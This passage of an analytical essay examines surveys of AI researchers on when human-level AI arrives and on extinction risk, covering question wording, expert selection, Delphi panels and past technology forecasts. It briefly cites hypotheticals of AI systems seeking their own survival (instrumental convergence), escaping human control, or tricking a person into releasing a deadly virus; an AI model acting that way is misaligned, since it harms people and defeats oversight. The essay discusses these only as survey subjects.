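The preliminary questions seem the more promising explanation. A respondent who has just searched for the job that will be hardest to automate has a difficult case in mind when she gives her date, while one who reads only the words "every task" may think about AI's general progress and never look for exceptions. This explanation fits another result from 2023, when the organisers asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median answer implied another 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question in the same round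 and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date for HLMI.

Some respondents may also have given later dates for FAOL because they misread the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would be a good reason for a later date. The survey's instructions rule out this reading, but respondents who had 15 minutes could make the same mistake as professional analysts.

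The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, so that trend doesn't depend on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so the direction of change over those six years depended on which question was asked.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

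Answers also depend on whether respondents estimate years or probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the chance that the milestone will have arrived within set periods, which for HLMI in 2023 were 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent got the same format throughout the survey.

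Respondents gave later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities than when they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the fixed-years group put the even chance of HLMI 34 years away, in about 2057, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. A forecaster with settled opinions would give consistent answers in both formats. If she thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should write "20 years" next to 50% in one format and "50%" next to 20 years in the other.

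To publish a single date, the organisers turn each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities into a curve. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and rise towards 100%, and choose the member of the family that passes closest to the three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i*'s curve gives to arrival within *t* years, the combined forecast for *n* respondents is the average height of all the curves,

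*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]/*n*

and the published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In 2023 it took 24 years, which gives 2047. About half of the respondents had used each format, so at that point the average for the fixed-years group was about as far below 50% as the average for the other group was above it.

Averaging the answers from both formats keeps the survey rounds comparable, because the mix of formats stays the same, but it doesn't remove the framing effect. The date of 2047 is an average of answers from two groups who would have agreed if they had answered in the same format, and nobody knows which format comes closer to what researchers believe.

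Fitting curves also attributes opinions to respondents that they never gave. Suppose a sceptic in the fixed-years group gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A gamma curve fitted to those points reaches 50% after about 120 years, although she gave no opinion on anything beyond year 40. She may think HLMI will never arrive, but every gamma curve approaches 100%, so the method treats her as expecting it late. This matters most for distant dates such as 2098, where the estimates from the fixed-years half of the sample are mostly extrapolation.

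The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable than the dates themselves. Grace and colleagues point out that even the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. They also compared only the fixed-probabilities respondents across the two rounds and found that forecast times fell by a statistically significant amount for both HLMI and FAOL. Researchers did change their minds in the fourteen months between the rounds, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

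### Versions of the extinction question

The wording matters much less for the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The table compares the 2023 answers to the three versions of that question with the answers to the earlier five-outcome question about the long-run effects of HLMI. The figures come from AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
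| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment (general version) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it (control version) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years (hundred-year version) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has extremely bad effects (one of five outcomes) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

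The control version describes a narrower event than the general version. People being unable to control advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction, but there are others, such as a government deliberately using AI to design a plague. The control version should therefore get the lower probability, but it got the higher one. The same thing almost certainly happened in 2022. AI Impacts lists that year's medians as 5%, 5% and 10% without matching them to the questions, but its 2023 list follows the order of the questions. If the 2022 list does too, the 10% belongs to the control version.

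Someone who gives 5% to all the ways AI could cause extinction can't coherently give 10% to one of them. Psychologists have found that people do make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when the added detail makes a story easier to imagine. But each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the question, so the group asked the narrower question could have a higher median even if every respondent was coherent.

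Some of the difference between 5% and 10% arises because people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump, as it did between 2023 and 2024. The median was 10% in the control group, where 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and 5% in the general group, where 47% did.

Chance probably doesn't explain the rest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for answers to the general version. If answers to the control version varied about as much, the means of two random groups of these sizes would differ by at least 3.2 points less than 1% of the time. So the wording seems to have had a small effect of its own. Naming a way for things to go wrong may have made disaster easier to picture. The sentence is also ambiguous, so some respondents may have assumed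 that humanity would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely this would be to end in catastrophe.

As expected, the hundred-year version produced a smaller share of high answers than the general version and a slightly lower mean, nearly nine tenths of the general version's. If the groups' opinions were otherwise the same, researchers on average place most of the danger within the next century, so critics can't dismiss their answers as speculation about the very distant future.

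The five-outcome question gives the most puzzling result, because this time the same people answered both kinds of question. They assigned extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%, but when later asked for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment, they averaged about 17% across the three versions. Grace and colleagues consider the two sets of answers close and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or something similar. The medians are close, but the means differ by a factor of almost two.

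Respondents' answers to the two questions could differ without contradicting each other. The five-outcome question covers only what happens after HLMI arrives, so a respondent who fears a catastrophe from weaker AI would count it only in the later question. Respondents could also put milder disasters under "on balance bad", which received 18% on average. Someone who expects people to lose control of their future but go on living comfortably might well choose that category, then count the same future as disempowerment in the later question.

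### What "disempowerment" adds

The organisers added "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. The aim is reasonable, but the wording leaves respondents to decide how bad a loss of power must be to count. One might think only of survivors controlled by hostile machines. Another might include a prosperous society that has gradually handed every important decision to AI systems and can't take them back. If the second respondent thinks this peaceful outcome has a 20% chance and extinction 1%, she will answer 21%, and a newspaper may report that she gives humanity a one-in-five chance of dying out.

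Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" may also bring different causes to mind. Extinction suggests weapons and pandemics, while disempowerment suggests economic competition and bad institutions. These causes call for quite different precautions. AI Impacts could easily separate the two outcomes by asking some respondents for a probability of each.

The phrase also makes it harder to compare the results with other surveys. The superforecasters who put the risk at 0.38% in the 2022 tournament were estimating only the risk of extinction, and only by 2100, so part of the gap between their figure and ESPAI's 10% must come from differences in the questions.

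Small changes to a borrowed question cause similar problems. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers of the Harvard event added "unimpeded" in a parenthesis to ESPAI's question and offered ranges of probabilities instead of a blank space. A respondent who expects governments to restrict AI could give a low answer to ESPAI's version and a high one to theirs without contradiction. This may have contributed to the audience's much higher median.

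### Percentages and "1 in X"

All versions of ESPAI collect answers as percentages, so comparing them can't show whether that format distorts the results. An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2022 tournament, suggests that it might. According to Grace and colleagues, the participants were college graduates rather than specialists, and they estimated the size of existential risks from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

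Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Risks that far apart call for different policies. The safety inspections in the earlier example are worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, but they would be an enormous waste of money at one in 20 million.

The experiment supports the suspicion that researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. They may think of probabilities as whole numbers from 0 to 100, and use a small one to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace gives several replies to this suspicion in the FAQ. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt she had to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why she would write 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and Grace asks what 10% and 50% mean if 5% means less than 1%. She accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1%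 might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median, because they are already below it.

These are good replies to the idea that people round tiny numbers up. They are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no number in mind until asked, and then pick one that seems suitably small on the scale they are given. On a scale from 0 to 100, that might be 5. After reading about lightning, it might be one in a million or one in ten million, which feel much alike to most people although the first is ten times the second.

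Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events permanently lowered estimates, people who had thought hard about AI would give lower figures than people who hadn't, but in ESPAI they don't. This is some evidence against a huge effect among researchers, but it isn't decisive, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell from this description whether the examples or the "1 in X" format lowered the estimates. It also doesn't show that the lower answers are better. Respondents who have just read the odds of dying by lightning may take them as a hint about how large an answer the organisers expect, even though lightning deaths have nothing to do with AI. Grace wrote in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, and that she would be surprised if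 others could reproduce it widely. AI researchers also have more quantitative training than the average graduate, which may make them less susceptible to the effect.

AI Impacts could easily have tested whether the answer format affected the best-known number from its 2023 survey, the median estimate of 5%. More than 1,300 people answered the general version of the question, and AI Impacts could have asked a few hundred of them to reply in the form "1 in X", some with examples and some without. If their median had stayed near 5%, that would have removed the most serious doubt about the estimate.

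### Asking for a number or asking what worries people

AI researchers can seem more or less worried about extinction depending on what a survey asks. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Portfolio reports that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. This was evidently the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), who collected answers from about 4,250 of them.

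The two results would be compatible even if the same people had produced both, because an open question about a person's main concern records only one concern from each respondent. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 10% chance but worried more about something already happening, such as deepfakes, none would name extinction as their main concern. The samples may also differ. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part.

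In a small poll by the website Cybernews in October 2026, the same people produced both patterns. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% of the 103 AI researchers said the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and another 28% chose economic and political effects, such as the concentration of power. Yet more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. The sample is too small to make the percentages reliable, but it shows that a person can hold both opinions.

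An open question misses any danger that a respondent takes seriously but ranks second, while a prompted question gets a number from everyone, including people who had never considered the matter. The 3% is therefore fair evidence that extinction is rarely the first thing on researchers' minds, and ESPAI is fair evidence that few of them dismiss it when asked. The open question is better suited to a journalist who wants to know what worries researchers most. The probabilities are more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for precautions, because a risk can justify precautions even if people seldom think about it.

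### What LEAP's scenario question measured

Readers sometimes misunderstand the answers to a question that respondents understood. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

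A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objected to presenting the results as probabilities. The experts had instead predicted what share of LEAP's panellists would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched each scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, the institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

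Two experts can give the same answer and hold very different beliefs. One might be sure that progress by 2030 will be hard to classify, so that 23% of the panel will call it rapid whatever happens. Another might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

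The words "most closely matched" also affect what the estimate means. Panellists must choose one of three descriptions, so they could choose the rapid one for a world in which AI has done much of what it describes but has cured no cancers. Even if there really were a 23% chance that the rapid description would be the best match, the chance of everything in it happening could be lower.

The institute sensibly asked about the panel's future opinion because it will be able to score those forecasts by counting votes in 2030, whereas nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid". The question has a definite answer, but readers find it harder to interpret. People who prefer forecasters with a measured record often face this trade-off, because the questions that organisers can score are seldom exactly the ones that governments want answered.

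### Which answers to trust

Grace and colleagues accept that if unimportant changes of wording greatly change the answers, even the average answer to any one question is a poor guide to the truth. By that standard, the estimated dates are the least reliable. Depending on the question, the same population of researchers expects machines to match people at everything within two decades or around the end of the century.

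This is awkward for anyone who gives weight to specialists. The case for deferring to AI researchers is strongest on technical matters, and few questions in the survey are more technical than when machines will be able to do a given task. Readers can still fairly infer that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner between 2022 and 2023, since the estimates moved earlier under both wordings and both formats. But readers have no good reason to adopt 2042 in particular, and they should be suspicious of anyone who quotes only one of the two dates.

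The extinction figures look much steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version and every round. These medians differ far less between wordings than individual answers differ between researchers. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 70%. Someone who defers to these researchers may therefore say that the typical respondent doesn't treat the danger as negligible, however AI Impacts phrases the question. But the medians could also be steady because many respondents write 5% out of habit for any unlikely disaster, and only a different answer format could show whether they do.

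Forecasters with a measured record work with probabilities every week, so it is reasonable to expect a change of format to sway them less than other people. But no one has yet shown that format has no effect on superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by giving two random groups of superforecasters the same extinction question, asking one group for a percentage and the other for a "1 in X" answer, and publishing both medians.

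Readers who would rather judge the arguments now have more reason to ignore the exact figures, but not to ignore the researchers. The FAOL respondents each had to name an occupation they expected machines to take over last. If they also explained their choices, a reader could consider whether the obstacles they described are real, which would help her more than knowing that the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2098.

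## Which specialists are asked, and how far the answer depends on it

Rewording ESPAI's extinction question moved the median between 5% and 10%, but when researchers put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, the median was around 50%. A reader who wants to defer to the experts therefore has to decide who they are. In an early poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) set out to learn what "the best experts" thought. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would match people by around 2040 to 2050. AI researchers are an obvious choice for that prediction, but no single discipline covers extinction.

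### Who counts as an expert on extinction

People who build AI systems know best what the systems can do, but most have specialised in making them work rather than in how people might lose control of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy puts P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 99%, so he has his own reasons for discounting the builders' views, but his comparison is fair.

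Safety researchers have studied the question more directly, asking whether a system could acquire goals its developers didn't intend and whether anyone could then stop it. But many of them chose this work because they were already worried. Some listeners also suspect that warnings from company staff are marketing, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. SMARTmania reports that when this came up in Palisade Research's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

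Risk analysts, who assess dangers such as reactor accidents, are practised at defining an outcome exactly and listing the ways it could happen. They still need a probability for each step, and for AI they would have to get many of these estimates from developers and safety researchers.

Social scientists have the best claim to expertise on how people will respond to AI. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the L.A. Times that people are handing more and more power to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. Political scientists and economists study why governments and companies make such choices. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) includes few of them because it recruits through AI conferences and journals. Social scientists, however, can't learn from past institutions how capable future machines will be.

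Some steps in the argument require knowledge from other fields. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a virus would more likely fail, because otherwise drug design would be very easy. Few authors at a machine-learning conference could judge who is right.

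No profession has expertise in every step from a new AI model to human extinction, so organisers could ask each group of specialists only about the steps it understands.

### Similar questions put to different groups

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the prevention of human extinction. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The table compares these with other groups' answers to similar questions. The ESPAI figures for 2023 come from Grace and colleagues.

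| Group | Date | Sample | Recruitment | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI authors, ESPAI general version | 2023 | 1,321 | Emails to recent authors at six leading venues | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI authors, ESPAI hundred-year version | 2023 | 655 | Same | Same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI authors, ESPAI general version | December 2024 | Part of 1,489 who answered one of three versions | Emails to recent authors | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
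| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Invitation to the summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | March 2026 | 89 | Chose to attend and completed both surveys | ESPAI general version, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% band |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | General-purpose models on one commercial platform | ESPAI general version, word for word | 10% |

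The two rows for ESPAI's general version are comparable, because the organisers asked the same question and recruited respondents in much the same way. The summit's result is best compared with ESPAI's hundred-year version, since both questions have a deadline. The summit's question also covered other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a later survey by LEAP, in which the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if AI progresses rapidly. As a rough estimate, if summit attendees divided their figure in the same way, AI would account for about 17 of their 25 percentage points, still more than three times the AI authors' 5%.

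Some of the remaining gap may come from the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, and some may come from different definitions of disempowerment. One attendee would not count a future without people as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. But the difference between the groups is too large for definitions alone to explain. The lowest answer among the 59 was 5%, which was the median answer among AI authors.

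The Harvard result can't be compared with the other rows, because the organisers changed the question and the audience had come to hear Nate Soares present the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked language models from 33 developers exactly the same question the AI authors had answered, five times at each available reasoning setting. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the AI authors gave. But the models are not equivalent to a panel of 241 experts, because their answers aren't independent, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

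More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or their answers may reflect more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone tries this, it seems sensible to give all 241 models together about as much weight as one well-read respondent.

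### How people sort themselves into fields

Two groups of specialists can give very different estimates even when neither knows more than the other. Imagine 1,000 students who have all read the same things about AI. Of these, 100 put the risk of extinction at 25%, and the other 900 put it at 3%. Among the 100 more worried students, 30 go into safety research and 10 into building AI. Among the other 900, 9 go into safety research and 270 into building AI. The median estimate is then 25% among safety researchers and 3% among builders, although nobody has learned anything since choosing a career.

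Specialists may also sort themselves by their views when they choose an employer. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports estimates from 44 people, and one commenter on it had correctly predicted that respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give much higher figures than everyone else.

Self-selection is more complicated at the companies building the most advanced systems, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to join them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most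 severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

The company researchers attributed the divide partly to what they had seen at work. One said colleagues remembered the objections from a few years earlier, which had "turned out to be false". But participants also said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies, and sceptics noted that companies that depend on investors gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

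Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. At the companies, leaders encourage staff to discuss the subject. Both groups may therefore be repeating what their colleagues find respectable.

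Field and his co-authors invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so their counts can't be generalized to the whole profession. People who expect rapid progress don't necessarily fear extinction. Some join AI companies because they expect that progress to cure diseases.

### Whether familiarity with safety research shows knowledge

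Safety researchers might worry more because they understand the problem better. Severin Field looked for evidence of this in a 2025 survey of AI experts in general. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. He recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his work.

Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on that second statement, academics 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57.

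Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Field asked about four concepts, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, but Field's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" the concept.

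People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. He describes the link as strong, but the correlation between these two answers was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The differences look larger on some other statements. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others.

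A few safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If they averaged 3.5 out of 4 on familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged about 1.1, a rough calculation shows that the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Field could test this by repeating the analysis without the safety researchers.

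The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could make the opposite argument, that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. Neither argument is convincing unless the missing knowledge would change people's minds. Theology students, for example, can usually explain more arguments for God's existence than engineers can, but many of them believed in God before they enrolled.

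Field's reading exercise was a better test because he assigned the passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Each passage took under five minutes to read. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

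People at the Harvard event had more time with the arguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of those with little previous knowledge raised their estimates after about an hour of talk and discussion, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the event, estimates had not differed significantly with knowledge of the subject, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher.

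The arguments can evidently persuade newcomers, at least for an evening. It is less clear that the event also informed them, because the main speaker argued for one side, although the moderator raised objections. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors. If knowing more simply made people more concerned, the best-informed attendees should have arrived with the highest estimates. Perhaps they had already heard good replies to the arguments that impressed the newcomers. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the result may not hold for AI researchers.

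In ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about the subject differed only slightly from the rest, which also suggests that any effect of knowledge is modest. Researchers could test for knowledge separately from concern, for example by asking safety researchers and other AI specialists to predict how a new model will behave in safety tests. If the safety researchers did consistently better, readers would have a reason to give their opinions more weight on questions of control.

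### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a broader group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

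The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The figure was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

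These percentages are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Someone who studies AI-enabled weapons may well have chosen the subject because it seemed dangerous. The risks also overlap, so readers can't add the percentages together.

The results depend even more on the definition of catastrophe. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or some equally grave harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if a human life is worth $100,000, and governments usually value lives at many times that when setting safety rules.

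Losses from ordinary crime could come close to the financial threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that cyber-enabled crime cost victims nearly $21 billion in 2025, counting only losses reported to the FBI. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. AI is involved in only some of this crime, but an expert who added up losses over the whole period could judge the harm "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths.

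Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. But they left $10 billion as the upper limit of "severe", the level below. An expert who expected losses of $50 billion therefore had no suitable level to choose, and may have rounded up to "catastrophic".

The same panel can give very different estimates depending on how much harm the question specifies. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

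LEAP's figures for 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, are far lower than the Delphi panel's, but they are for the death of a tenth of humanity. For the smaller disaster, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happens by 2050, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives roughly 16%, which is within the range of the Delphi panel's figures for its most serious risks. The two panels may therefore appear to disagree largely because they were estimating different things. If Saeri and colleagues repeated their study with separate questions about deaths and money, readers could see how many of the 18 risks still had a 10% chance of killing a million people.

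## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Goldman thought that experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence about them, but no expert has a track record of predicting extinction. Specialists have long forecast other things, such as when a technology will arrive or what it will cost, and many of their target dates have passed. Those forecasts are the closest thing to a test of whether people who know a technology can predict its development decades ahead.

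### Three sets of forecasts that have come due

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, which began as the research arm of the US Air Force, set out to collect expert forecasts for the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 responded, half of them RAND staff or consultants (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). The respondents formed six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and the prevention of war, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. This was an early use of the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues applied to AI risks six decades later.

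For most developments, Gordon and Helmer reported the median year by which the experts saw an even chance of the development happening. These dates could change greatly between rounds. For the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the question between rounds because they suspected that panellists understood it in different ways, so the change may have come as much from the new wording as from the exchange of reasons.

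Gordon and Helmer used the panels' answers to assemble a picture of the world in 1984. It was broadly right about contraception, communications satellites and organ transplants. It also included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, but nobody has yet flown to another planet. They expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars, a universal language would have evolved through automated communication, and the world population would be 5.1 billion, about a billion below the actual figure.

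Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, lists the RAND study's hits and misses but doesn't give a score. Any score would be easy to misread. If experts are well calibrated and name the year by which they see an even chance of each development, only about half of the developments should happen by the years named. If 90% had happened on time, the panel would have been too pessimistic about progress.

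In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", the second-highest point on the scale. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best-rated forecasts included the use of computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

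Kahn and Wiener had sounded much surer than that. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true. He cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1, or about 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list higher odds. He allows that they might have meant a likelihood of only 65% to 90% for each. Even then they would have been overconfident, because 65% is well above 45%.

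The forecasts in the third study were much more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published around the 1990s, one of which was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. The scientists counted a technology as available if any developed country had a tested prototype, a company was selling it, or somebody was using it, even experimentally.

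### Why one study finds 76% and another 14%

Other retrospective studies disagree even more. In the table, the mental-health and general technology figures are from Kott and Perconti's summary of earlier research.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | 33 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | about 45% |
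| Military technologies | 20–30 | Average score from Army experts | 76% |
| Developments in mental health care | 30 | The development happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Technology forecasts collected by Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction. Under their rule, a prediction made in 2000 that armed robots would exist in 2020 would be correct only if the robots appeared between 2014 and 2026. If the robots appeared in 2010, the forecast would be a failure under that rule but a complete success under Kott and Perconti's, because the robots existed by 2020.

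Assessors also have to decide what a forecast meant. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives several examples from 1964, which match items in Gordon and Helmer's study. One is that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate "reliable" forecasts must be. Another is that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Thousands of people could use early computer networks in that period, but billions could not until much later, so whether the forecast counts as right depends on how the assessor defines "wide".

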